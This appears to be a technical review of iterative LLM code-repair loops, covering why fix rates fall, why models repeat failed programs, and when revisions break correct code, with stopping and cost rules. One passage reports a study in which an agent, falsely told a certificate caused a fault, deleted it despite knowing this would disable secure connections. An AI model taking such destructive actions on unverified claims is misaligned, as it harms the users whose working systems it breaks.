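| Beta distribution | 25% | 17% | 12.5% | 8% | 4.5% |
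| Exponential decay | 25% | 17% | 11% | 5% | 0.7% |

The exponential rate halves about every 1.7 turns. The Beta rate takes two turns to halve, four more to halve again, and then another eight. Under the exponential curve, about 44% of the failures remain unsolved however many turns the model gets, while under the Beta curve 34% remain after ten turns and 11% after 100. The two rates are still only about one percentage point apart at turn 3, so four or five revisions are hardly enough to distinguish them.

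The mix of errors changes as a loop runs. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) tested four models on three datasets and found that the models often resolved syntax and runtime errors quickly, while logic errors remained. In their study of execution traces, Adnan and Kuhn report that assertion failures made up 47% to 55% of errors during earlier repair runs on BigCodeBench, but 79% of the failures still unsolved after five revisions. The two figures come from different Qwen models, but the difference is in the direction expected from selection.

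Arimbur's counts allow a rough test of whether selection alone explains why later turns correct less. If each program's chance of repair stayed the same from turn to turn, the ratio of expected repairs at one turn to those at the turn before could never fall, because late repairs would come increasingly from hard programs, whose number shrinks slowly. In the invented example, this ratio rises from 43% to 46% to 53%. In Arimbur's counts, it rises and then falls. On MBPP, the seven models repaired 278, 64, 36 and 9 programs at successive turns, which gives ratios of 23%, 56% and 25%. On HumanEval, the ratios are 27%, 76% and 25%.

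The fourth revision made 9 repairs on MBPP and 4 on HumanEval, but it would have needed about 20 and about 12 to keep the last ratio from falling. Something besides selection may therefore have reduced the number of repairs. But these counts are small, and chance could account for much of the shortfall.

### Repeating the same program

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 over ten attempts at revision, using tasks from HumanEval, MBPP+ and the introductory and competition parts of APPS. The first revision accounted for 53% of the total gain in the share of tests passed. About 38% of the runs that never recovered produced the same wrong program in all ten attempts.

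That figure comes from runs where the model received only a critique. When it also received the full history of its revisions, about 49% of the unrecovered runs repeated the same program throughout. Adding the history did not raise the recovery rate overall, and it lowered the rate by 7.5 percentage points on the competition problems.

When the model repeats a program, the execution check returns the same result. The next turn then starts with no new information, and only randomness in sampling can lead the model to a different program. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) describes a looser version of this, in which coding agents regenerate patches that differ only in a renamed variable or a shifted condition. It also describes the opposite failure, in which an agent abandons its approach after one failed attempt and leaves fragments of several unrelated fixes.

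A model may repeat a failed program because it can see that program, or because the program is its most likely answer to the task. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated these explanations by varying what three Qwen2.5-Coder models saw when they retried failed MBPP+ programs. Each model had up to eight retries, with the same randomness in every condition. The table shows the share of initial failures that the models repaired, calculated from the published scores.

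| What the model saw at each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 42% | 45% | 38% |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 28% | 28% | 32% |
| Its failed program and the test result | 28% | 34% | 35% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 28% | 36% | 41% |

When the prompt included the model's failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when the prompt contained only the task. Most of the repetition therefore came from including the program. Prompt length doesn't seem to be responsible, because adding two solved examples from other tasks made no measurable difference.

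The same experiment also supports the selection explanation. A model that sees only the task can't get stuck on an earlier attempt, yet Verma found that the gain from each retry shrank quickly whatever the model saw. The first two retries brought 46% to 53% of the total gain. If the models had fixed a constant share of the remaining failures at each retry, the first two would have brought only about 30%.

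Seeing the failed program lowered the final score less for better models. The drop was 13.8 points for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B but only 1.9 points for the 7B Qwen model. Verma attributes this to the quality of the first attempt, since a better program does less harm as a starting point. Part of the difference arises because a weaker model has more initial failures on which to lose points. As a share of those failures, the drop was 17% for DeepSeek-Coder and 7% for Qwen.

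*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested even smaller models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 290 cases in which eight earlier samples had all failed. Fresh samples solved 26 cases, while retries that showed the model only its failed code solved 8. Retries that also included facts from the failed run solved 26. Generic text in the same format helped much less, so the facts themselves seem to have mattered. Verma also found that showing small models only their failed code hurts them, but found no similar benefit from adding test results.

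*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined the probabilities behind this behaviour in five models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. In 90% to 100% of cases, a record of a failed action made that action more likely relative to the right one. In four of the five models, the record raised the probability of both actions, but it raised that of the failed one more. The same pattern appeared in program repair. Removing the text of the failed program while keeping the diagnosis reversed the effect, which suggests that the models were copying text from their context.

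### Errors that lead to more errors

A wrong answer can also lead a model to make a similar mistake, even if the model doesn't copy it exactly. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two wrong drafts and told them to check each draft before answering. One of the eight benchmarks was input prediction on 211 CRUXEval functions, chosen because strong open models had given both right and wrong answers for them.

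| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.2% | 81.0% | 77.9% |
| Nemotron-32B | 77.1% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.8% | 54.9% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.5% | 40.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.3% | 42.4% | 40.5% |

Each model was tested on the same functions in all three columns, so task difficulty can't explain the drop. Accuracy also fell on most benchmarks when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong and warned against copying its answer. A failed execution check puts a model in a similar situation, except that these drafts came from the strongest open models on each task and not always from the model being tested.

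Cheng and colleagues tested what the models carried over from a wrong draft, using a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They wrote each solution as a tree of operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Answers written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than answers written from scratch, so the models had kept part of the draft's structure even when they changed the answer.

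The strongest models lost less accuracy after seeing a wrong draft. GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on one set of competition mathematics problems and by less than a point on another. Cheng and colleagues did not test it on code, so we don't know how much a frontier model's own wrong prediction would mislead it there.

Past errors can also do harm when they were made on other steps of a task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a long list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. They scored only whether each new addition was right, so an old mistake did not count against the model twice.

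The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This held even for models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when the history was correct. Sinha and colleagues propose that this happens because a language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a history full of errors is another error. Removing older turns reduced the effect.

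Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This seems to conflict with *Contextual Drag*, in which wrong drafts did hurt reasoning models' performance. The tasks may explain the difference. A model working out the next addition can copy little from a wrong total, but a model shown a wrong draft can copy a complete approach to the problem it has to solve. A revision loop is closer to the second case. However, *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept improving over several revisions while the other models tested levelled off early.

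### Damage from wrong directions

A revision can also start from a program that earlier turns have made worse. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) gave five models 538 faulty Python programs, each with an instruction about what to change. Some instructions named the real fault, while others confidently named a different part of the code. One program crashed whenever it tried to call its method for moving backwards, because the method's name was misspelled. When the instruction wrongly placed the fault in the method for turning right, the model rewrote that method and left the misspelling in place.

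GPT-5.3 Codex repaired 96% of the programs when given correct instructions and 85% when given wrong ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 90% and 60%. When asked separately to judge the wrong instructions, the models usually classified them as wrong.

Jaiswal and colleagues then took the programs that a wrong instruction had made worse and gave the models up to five more wrong instructions for each. They put the programs that still failed through an ordinary repair loop of up to five turns, in which the models got a failing test as feedback and no outside instructions. Most of these programs never passed. When the models started from the original faulty programs instead, they made most of their repairs in the first two turns and then revisited the same parts of the code.

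The comparison doesn't establish the study's conclusion that the damage is largely irrecoverable, because the two repair experiments used different sets of programs. The damaged set contained only programs that had kept failing through all the earlier turns, so they may have been harder from the beginning. A fairer test would run the same repair loop on the original versions of those programs. The study also counted a run as unrecovered if the model reached its 5,000-token limit before writing usable code.

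In *Poison Valleys*, Skarich (2026) traced how a single early misconception becomes faulty code. One task was to add a function to a queue stored on disk that would claim several items at once, or none if any claim failed. The planted misconception was that marking claimed items as ready again after a failure is equivalent to never claiming them. This is wrong because another program that reads the queue in the meantime will find the items taken. When the repair plan contained this misconception, 23 of 25 programs failed the checks for this fault and passed all the other checks.

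Skarich inserted such misconceptions into either the explanation of the bug or the plan for fixing it. The failure rate was higher with a wrong plan than with a wrong explanation, by 32.2 percentage points on the queue task and 28.9 points on a shortest-path task. A model can ignore a wrong explanation and still write correct code, but a plan already specifies the operations the code will perform.

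A failed program can also contain the misconception, so a model that edits the program may keep the misconception without restating it. This would fit the CodeI/O++ study, in which second revisions often repeated the same incorrect reasoning. But Skarich gave models only one attempt at each task, so that experiment doesn't show whether they would have dropped the misconception after a failed check.

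### Weighing the two causes

The clearest evidence for the role of task difficulty comes from *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which drew several first answers for each task. A failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if another first answer to the same task had passed. Even if every such program recovered within ten attempts, fewer than 3% would recover on tasks where no first answer had passed. By comparison, the misunderstandings in the invented example have an 18% chance of being fixed in ten turns. With differences this large between tasks, the fix rate would fall steeply even if models never repeated themselves.

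Many of the runs on the harder tasks may also have been stuck, so the ratio doesn't show that the models couldn't solve those tasks. Adnan and Kuhn found that six fresh samples solved 22% of the BigCodeBench tasks that five revisions had left unsolved, so the loops had evidently missed solutions that the models could produce. However, a few more revisions would also have solved some of these tasks, and the study did not include that comparison.

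The results also show a sign of selection. A single fresh sample solved 9.4% of these leftover tasks. If all the tasks had been equally hard, six samples would have solved about 45% of them, but they solved only about half that. The successes were concentrated in a minority of tasks, even though the samples were independent and earlier ones could not influence later ones.

Selection probably explains most of the early fall in corrections, since the fall occurs whether or not the model can see its earlier attempts. Getting stuck matters more for small models and in later turns, when many of the remaining runs repeat a program that has already failed. There is too little evidence on current frontier models to estimate how much each contributes.

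### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could measure the two shares by restarting the loop on the programs that still fail. They would revise a large set of failed programs in the usual way. Before each later turn, they would also take every program that still fails, go back to its turn 0 version and original feedback, and let the model make a new first revision with different random choices. Both branches have the same tasks and starting programs, so only the attempts in between can cause a systematic difference.

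Let r(t) be the fix rate of the continuing loop at turn t, and s(t) the fix rate of the restarted revision on the same programs. The total fall then splits into two parts:

r(1) − r(t) = [r(1) − s(t)] + [s(t) − r(t)]

The first bracket measures selection, because it compares all the initial failures with the harder ones that remain. The second measures the effect of the intermediate attempts. Suppose the first revision fixes 30% of the failures, the third fixes 8%, and a restarted revision fixes 18% of the programs still failing before the third. Selection then accounts for 12 points of the 22-point fall, and getting stuck accounts for the other 10. The second bracket would be negative if the feedback from the intermediate attempts helped more than the failed attempts hurt.

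The restarted revision still shows the model its first failed program, which may keep it on a bad approach. A third branch could begin with a different failed program for the same task, and a fourth could use fresh samples. Verma's study used much of this design, including a notice without content that separates the effect of seeing the program from the effect of the feedback, but it compared complete runs of eight retries and did not branch at each turn.

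The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. With 200 surviving programs in each branch, a difference between 8% and 18% would be about three times its standard error. Arimbur's seven models together had 270 MBPP programs left before the third revision.

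## When a revision breaks a correct answer

Later turns can reduce the number of right answers when a loop keeps revising answers that are already right and the model breaks some of them. A falling fix rate makes later turns less worthwhile, but it can't reduce that number by itself.

### The break-even point

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, describe each turn as a balance between repairs and damage. Let q be the share of answers that are right before the turn, α the fix rate and β the break rate. Wrong answers make up 1 − q of the total, and the model fixes a share α of them. Right answers make up q, and the model breaks a share β of them. The turn therefore changes the share of right answers by

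change in q = (1 − q)α − qβ

The two terms cancel when (1 − q)α = qβ. Solving for q gives the break-even point:

q = α ÷ (α + β)

Another turn does harm on average if the share of right answers is already above the break-even point. If a turn corrects 30% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones, that point is 30 ÷ (30 + 5), or about 86%.

The fix rate usually falls from turn to turn, so the break-even point falls too. In this invented example, the break rate stays at 5% on every turn.

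| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the turn | 70.0% | 75.5% | 74.2% |
| Fix rate | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Break-even point | 86% | 67% | 50% |
| Points gained from repairs | 9.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Points lost to breaks | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Right after the turn | 75.5% | 74.2% | 71.8% |

The model breaks correct answers at a steady rate from turn to turn. The second and third turns lower accuracy because they fix too few wrong answers to offset the correct ones they break.

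The calculation assumes that the model revises every answer, right or wrong. If a reliable check stops the loop as soon as an answer passes, β is zero and another turn can't lower the total.

### Three forced revisions

To measure what happens without such a stop, Gao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-7B revise its programs even when they were already right. They started with 30 faulty HumanEval programs from the FeedbackEval benchmark and ran each with every combination of six types of feedback and five random seeds, for a total of 900 runs of three revisions each. A program counted as right only if it passed the tests used for feedback and two other test sets that the model never saw.

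In 150 of the runs, the model received an execution trace of its current program before each revision.

| Runs with current traces | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current correctness | 82.0% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| Cumulative success | 82.0% | 84.7% | 85.3% |

Since every program was wrong at the start, these percentages are enough to work out both rates for the second revision. Before that revision, 123 programs were right and 27 had never been right. Cumulative success rose by four programs, so the revision fixed 4 of those 27, or 15%. Only 101 programs were right afterwards, so it must have broken 26 of the 123, or 21%. At these rates, the break-even point is 41%, half the 82% of programs that were already right.

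By the end, the model had written a right program and then lost it in 24 of the 150 runs.

The pattern was different when the model learned only whether its current program had passed. The current program was then correct in 70.0% of cases after the first revision, 70.0% after the second and 72.0% after the third. Compared with this feedback, traces led to a much better first revision but a slightly worse final result. Gao and colleagues don't conclude that longer loops are harmful in general, because a normal loop would have stopped many of these runs as soon as a program passed.

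### Feedback from an older version

These runs don't allow a fair comparison of which feedback causes the most damage, because the feedback also affects which programs become right. Gao and colleagues therefore saved one wrong and one right version of a program for each of 27 tasks. They had the model revise each saved version once per trial, varying the feedback and using five random seeds. The prompt allowed the model to return the program unchanged. They then repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B.

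The table shows how many of the 135 revisions of right programs broke them.

| Feedback on a right program | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Current pass/fail result | 0 | 4 |
| Current trace | 5 | 4 |
| No feedback | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text as long as the old trace | 2 | 17 |
| Trace from the wrong version | 12 | 34 |

With the 14B model, old traces from the wrong version broke 25% of the correct programs, while current traces broke 3%, a difference of 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 37). Part of the damage seems to come from giving the model a long, useless text, since neutral text also broke 17 programs. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between old traces and neutral text was not statistically significant, nor were any of the differences for the 7B model.

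An outdated failure report can lead a model to restore a bug that has already been fixed. In one task, the function should encrypt text by moving each letter four places along the alphabet. An earlier version moved letters 12 places, and a later version corrected this. When the 7B model received the corrected version with the genuine failure report from the earlier one, it changed the 4 back to 12 with all five seeds.

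With current traces, the 14B model also fixed 120 of the 135 wrong programs, or 89%. With that fix rate and a break rate of 3%, revision breaks even when about 97% of the programs are right beforehand, so accurate feedback can make it worthwhile to revise every program. However, Gao and colleagues had chosen tasks for which the 7B model had already produced a right program, which makes high fix rates more likely.

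Newer models can also damage correct work when someone wrongly blames it for a problem. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as agents on 365 tasks. In one task, a message blamed a security certificate for a website fault. One agent found no replacement certificate and recognised that removing the existing one would disable secure connections, but still removed it. MiniMax-M2.7 damaged correct work most often, in 60% of its runs.

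These tasks are harder than checking an old trace. Mao and colleagues withheld the decisive facts from the agent, so it could not find out whether the accusation was true by running anything. The safe response was to leave the work unchanged and ask for evidence.

### Looking for bugs without running the code

In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026), Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B look for bugs without any feedback. The models checked 800 C++ programs that people had submitted to programming contests, some correct and some incorrect. The prompts didn't include test results, a record of earlier changes, or the problem that the program was meant to solve.

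In one version, the model rewrote the whole file at each turn. In the other, it named the most important bug and replaced one passage of code. The table gives the rates per turn under settings without randomness.

| Model and type of edit | Right at start: fix rate | Right at start: break rate | Wrong at start: fix rate | Wrong at start: break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, piecemeal | 6.2% | 29.3% | 2.3% | 26.1% |
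| Gemini, whole file | 4.0% | 16.5% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen, piecemeal | 4.1% | 42.4% | 0.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen, whole file | 1.6% | 9.9% | 1.9% | 6.3% |

The rates cover every turn of a run, so if the model breaks a program that started right, its later attempts to repair that program count towards the fix rate. Only Gemini's whole-file edits to programs that started wrong had a fix rate above the break rate, and their break-even point was 58%. For its piecemeal edits to programs that started right, the break-even point was 17%.

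With more randomness, the rates at which whole-file rewrites broke correct programs all fell below 2% per turn, while piecemeal edits still broke 19% to 39%. Those runs could last 100 turns, so the low whole-file rates probably include many turns after the program had stopped changing.

Many runs without randomness ended in a cycle. In these runs, the same program always leads to the same edit, so a loop that returns to an earlier version repeats itself forever. In one case, Gemini's output included an explanation that the length of a domain name should be `l - k + 1`, but its edit replaced that expression with `l - k`. At the next turn, its output included an argument against `l - k + 1`, but its edit restored that expression.

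Some cycles alternated between a right and a wrong program, so the final result depended on when the loop stopped. Piecemeal edits produced more and longer cycles. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that rewriting the whole file helps the model keep its logic consistent, whereas a local change may require a compensating change elsewhere.

Making a model less likely to edit doesn't solve the problem. Wang-Lin and colleagues found a direction in Qwen's internal activations that separates programs the model represents as buggy from those it represents as correct. When they pushed the activations away from "buggy", the model stopped editing, so it preserved every correct program but fixed none of the wrong ones.

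More recent models do much better when they know what the program should do. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) asked six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, to compare short Python and Java programs with written requirements and to explain and fix any fault they found, all without running the code. The models rejected 16.0% of the programs labelled right, and 17.5% of their edits to those programs failed the tests or didn't run, which gives a break rate of 2.8%. They also rejected 99.2% of the buggy programs, and 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests, which gives a fix rate of about 92%.

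The break-even point is again about 97%. Both rates are for short functions, many from well-known benchmarks. The labels are also imperfect, as Farrag later found defects in 79 of the programs that an initial audit had accepted as correct, so some apparent false alarms were justified. Stronger models raised fewer false alarms. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the programs labelled correct, compared with 18.6% for Haiku.

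Letting a model run code doesn't help it judge a program if it runs only its own replacement, because a successful run of the replacement doesn't show that the original was faulty. Farrag also tested OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-6.2 Astra, which rejected 26 of 143 correct programs. The agent issued commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix.

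### Test results compared with self-criticism

*Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (Kim, 2026) compared revision with and without execution on the same first answers. Seven models each wrote programs for the same three Python benchmarks. With Self-Debug, the model saw the results of some tests and revised its program once. With Self-Refine, it reviewed its program without running it and then revised it.

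| Change in the share of right programs | Self-Debug | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations with a gain | 16 | 4 |
| No change | 5 | 1 |
| Combinations with a loss | 0 | 16 |
| Largest change | +9.57 points | −8.07 points |

Self-Debug rarely broke correct programs, even though the model got a revision turn after passing the tests, when it could leave the program unchanged. Self-Refine often broke more programs than it repaired. Rykhtik (2026), in *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, points out that the final score included the tests Self-Debug used. Self-Debug's gains therefore come partly from seeing some of the tests in advance. This doesn't explain why Self-Refine left most combinations worse than at turn 0.

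*One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* traces similar losses on LiveCodeBench to a critic model that described nonexistent flaws in working programs. The model revising those programs then introduced real bugs. Using a smaller model as the critic made this worse.

### Protecting the right version

The simplest safeguard is to stop as soon as the program passes its check. Gao and colleagues applied different stopping rules to their 900 recorded runs. When the loop stopped as soon as the model marked its program as finished, 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong. Also requiring the program to pass the visible tests reduced this to 2.4%. The share of runs that ended with a correct, accepted program rose from 70.3% to 77.8%, because programs that failed the tests got another revision.

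Some loops have to continue after a pass, such as when the user wants another feature. The software can then save the last version that passed and restore it if a later revision fails the check. This also protects against replies that contain no usable program. All five correct programs that the 7B model broke with current traces belonged to one task, where it replied only that it was done. The software treated this as a new version and lost the working code. Gao and colleagues recommend that the model choose explicitly whether to keep the program, change it or hand the problem to someone else.

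The software also guards against using outdated traces. Before running the tests, it computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the code does, and stores it with the trace, along with a hash of the tests. Before the next revision, it compares the stored hashes with the current ones. If either differs, it runs the tests again instead of passing on the old result.

Gao and colleagues checked how many of the 14B model's 69 breaks these rules would have prevented. Rejecting traces from another version of the program would have blocked 34, and treating replies without code as a decision to keep the program would have blocked two more. Restoring the saved version whenever a revision failed an additional set of tests would have blocked 67, because it protects against many causes of damage, not only mismatched traces.

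These safeguards can also hinder repairs. In a new experiment with the 7B model, Gao and colleagues compared an ordinary loop, which accepted every readable change, with a guarded loop that used all of these rules. Each ran for up to three steps on the same 27 tasks.

| Outcome | Ordinary loop | Guarded loop |
|---|---|---|
| Right programs broken | 13 of 135 | 0 of 135 |
| Wrong programs repaired | 100 of 135 | 93 of 135 |
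| Right programs at the end | 222 of 270 | 228 of 270 |
| Right programs accepted as finished | 219 of 270 | 211 of 270 |

The guarded loop likely lost repairs partly because it rejects any change that doesn't pass all its tests. A model that fixes one of two faults then has to start again from the version with both. The guarded loop also failed to accept 17 correct programs as finished, compared with three in the ordinary loop.

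If a broken program counts the same as a missed repair, the guarded loop leaves more right programs when 13q > 7(1 − q), where q is the share of programs that are right at the start. This holds when q is above 35%. The threshold is very uncertain, because all 13 breaks came from three tasks and the difference in breaks was not statistically significant.

Mao and colleagues also found that giving their agents a gate that responded to warning signs during a run reduced the damage from false accusations by 74%.

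### When the tests are weak

A saved version is only as trustworthy as the tests it passed. If they accept a wrong program, the safeguards protect the wrong answer.

Rykhtik tested whether revision broke correct answers from two small models on 72 Python, database and command-line tasks. The loop stopped when an answer passed the public checks, and separate tests determined whether it was correct. Every correct first answer passed the public checks, so the loop never revised one and broke none. But 17 of the 54 first answers that passed from Ornith 1.5 9B were wrong, as were 9 of the 49 from Gemma 4 E4B. The loop didn't revise those either, so even if every later revision had succeeded, the models could have solved only 76.4% and 87.5% of the tasks, respectively.

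The checks were very weak for 16 of the 40 Python problems. These had no examples that the software could run, so a program passed if it loaded and contained the right function. On those problems, 9 of the 16 answers accepted from Ornith were wrong, compared with 4 of 19 on the problems with runnable examples. Gemma's results showed no such difference.

Weak tests can also let a revision damage code that worked. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a program that decodes messages containing a device's position, time and status. The program needed one new check to make sure enough data remained before it read the status. The model added six checks, including one that skips the time if a message is too short, which makes the program read part of the time as the status and record false data. All the tests passed because none used an incomplete message of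 this kind.

Gao and colleagues tested a guard on 24 real bugs from Python projects and found that it made matters worse. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the ordinary loop accepted three programs as finished, all correct. The guarded loop accepted nine, six of them wrong. The guarded loop's tests had passed faulty changes, and it could treat a saved version that passed as finished even if the agent had not submitted it. All six wrong programs came from two bugs, so they illustrate how the guard can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

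When faulty tests reject correct programs, the model revises those programs and may break them. If the tests reject 20% of correct programs and the model breaks 10% of those, the overall break rate is 2%. In Arimbur's HumanEval results, the fourth revision fixed about 4% of the remaining failures, when roughly 90% of all programs were correct. At those rates, a revision would lower accuracy whenever more than 67% of programs were already correct, so the fourth revision would gain 0.4 percentage points and lose 1.8.

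## Revise again, start afresh or stop

With a reliable check, another turn can't reduce the number of right answers, but it still uses tokens and time. A fresh sample may be a better use of both, and on some tasks neither another turn nor a fresh sample is worth running. Studies that compare revision with fresh samples often disagree, partly because they measure resource use in different units.

### What each attempt costs

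For a fresh sample, the model reads the task and writes a program. For a revision, it also reads a failed program and the feedback. Let P be the number of tokens in the task, L in a program and F in the feedback. If the model rereads only its last attempt, the costs are

fresh sample = P + L

revision = P + (L + F) + L

and every revision costs about the same. If the conversation keeps all earlier attempts, revision turn t costs

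P + t(L + F) + L

and n revisions together cost

n(P + L) + (L + F) × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

The last term grows with the square of the number of turns. The table shows the effect for an invented 300-token task, with 200-token programs and 100 tokens of feedback.

| Tokens used | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 4 | Turn 10 | Total for ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 5,000 |
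| Revision, last attempt only | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Revision, whole history | 800 | 1,100 | 1,700 | 3,500 | 21,500 |

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) calls this growth in coding agents a "token snowball". The formulas count every token equally, but providers usually charge more for tokens a model writes than for those it reads, and often discount text it has recently read, so the difference in price can be smaller than the difference in tokens.

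A long history also takes up memory. *The Art of Repair* (Vallecillos Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025) reports that repairing a single Java bug could require up to 200 GB of graphics memory after repeated revisions.

Fresh samples finish sooner than the same number of revisions because they can run in parallel, while each revision has to wait for the previous result. If a call takes ten seconds and a test run takes two, five parallel samples finish in 12 seconds and five revisions take a minute. But the parallel batch uses tokens on all five samples even if the first one passes. Each attempt also needs its own test run, so for a large project with a slow test suite, the number of attempts may matter more than the number of tokens.

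### The decision rule

Let r be the chance that the next revision solves the task, s the chance that a fresh sample solves it, and c(r) and c(s) their costs. Revision is the better choice when

r ÷ c(r) > s ÷ c(s)

If a solved task is worth V in the same units as the costs, the loop should stop when both rV < c(r) and sV < c(s).

Both chances apply only to the tasks that are still unsolved. A model that solves 70% of all tasks at turn 0 might solve only 10% of its failures with a second sample, because the failures are mostly hard tasks. Using 70% for s would greatly overestimate the benefit of a fresh sample.

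The next table applies the rule at each turn of a run that has used only revisions so far. The fix rates are Arimbur's HumanEval totals for seven models. The token counts come from the invented task above, and the fresh samples' chances of success are assumptions.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix rate | 34% | 14% | 12% | 4% |
| Fresh sample's chance (assumed) | 15% | 8% | 6% | 5% |
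| Successes per 100,000 tokens: revision, last attempt only | 43 | 18 | 15 | 5 |
| Successes per 100,000 tokens: revision, whole history | 43 | 13 | 9 | 2 |
| Successes per 100,000 tokens: fresh sample | 30 | 16 | 12 | 10 |

If the model rereads only its last attempt, revising is better for three turns. If it rereads the whole history, a fresh sample is better from turn 2. At turn 4, a success takes an average of 10,000 tokens with fresh samples and at least 20,000 with revisions. The loop should therefore stop if a solved task is worth less than 10,000 tokens.

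Starting afresh may be better than revising when waiting time matters, because fresh samples can run in parallel. At turn 2, four of them would take about as long as one revision. If their chances of success were independent, at least one would succeed 28% of the time, compared with 14% for the revision. The true figure would be lower than 28%, because samples tend to fail together on hard tasks.

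The rule also slightly undervalues fresh samples because it is based only on the next attempt. A fresh sample that fails still gives the model a new program to revise. If, at turn 4, a first revision of this new program had a 10% chance of success, the sample and its revision together would yield 11.5 successes per 100,000 tokens, compared with 10 for the sample alone.

### Comparisons at equal cost

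Comparing revised programs with turn 0 measures the effect of the extra attempts as well as that of the feedback. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, were among the first to compare revision with the same total number of fresh samples. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama write several first programs for each task and one or more revisions of each program that failed. On 300 tasks from APPS, a collection of programming problems, GPT-4 did 5% better than fresh samples when it wrote ten first programs and revised each once, but 3% worse when it wrote two and revised each ten times. Its best combination gained 8%.

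The ten revisions in that experiment all started from the same failed program, so they were ten separate tries at the first revision. The result is evidence against repeating the first revision many times, but it doesn't measure how well a second or third revision would do. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a wider range of first programs helps because at least one is more likely to be close to a correct solution.

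They also found that revision and new samples tend to work well on the same tasks, so r and s rise and fall together. This makes it hard to predict from a task's difficulty which option is better. The quality of the feedback had a clearer effect. When people explained the faults instead of GPT-4, the share of GPT-4's repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

*What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis and colleagues, 2024) examined sequence length directly. Llama 3.1 70B could write 100 programs for each contest problem and submit ten for final scoring. It did best when it divided the 100 programs into sequences of at most three: turn 0 and two revisions. When the researchers counted sequences instead of programs, results appeared to keep improving as sequences got longer.

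With a budget of just three programs, the best choice depended on the model.

| Share of problems solved | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fresh samples | 27.6% | 27.3% | 32.9% |
| One program and up to two revisions | 23.1% | 29.5% | 35.4% |
| The same, with prompts to reason about the problem | 31.5% | 31.5% | 40.1% |

The last row doesn't fairly compare revision with fresh samples, because reasoning prompts also raised GPT-4o's score with fresh samples, to 29.0%. Zheng and colleagues found that detailed feedback could make the programs more alike. This matters most with a large budget, where many attempts help because they differ.

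### Choosing the next program to revise

These studies fixed the division between revisions and fresh samples in advance. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, instead choose the next step from the results so far. Their algorithm, REx, treats each program as a bet whose odds get worse every time a revision of it fails. It works as follows:

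1. Start with a collection that contains only an empty program. Revising the empty program means generating a fresh sample.
2. For each program in the collection, draw a random number from the distribution Beta(1 + Ch, 1 + C(1 − h) + N). Here h is the share of tests the program passes, N is the number of times the model has revised it without success, and C sets how much the test results count. For the empty program, use Beta(1, 1 + N).
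3. Pick the program with the highest number and have the model revise it, usually showing it one failed test chosen at random.
4. If the new program passes every test, stop. Otherwise, add 1 to N for the program just revised, put the new program in the collection and go back to step 2.

The average of the numbers drawn for a program is (1 + Ch) ÷ (2 + C + N). Tang and colleagues print 2C instead of C in the denominator, but that doesn't follow from their distribution. With C set to 10, the averages are:

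| | No failed revisions | 3 failed revisions | 10 failed revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that passes 8 of 10 tests | 75% | 60% | 41% |
| Program that passes 3 of 10 tests | 33% | 27% | 18% |
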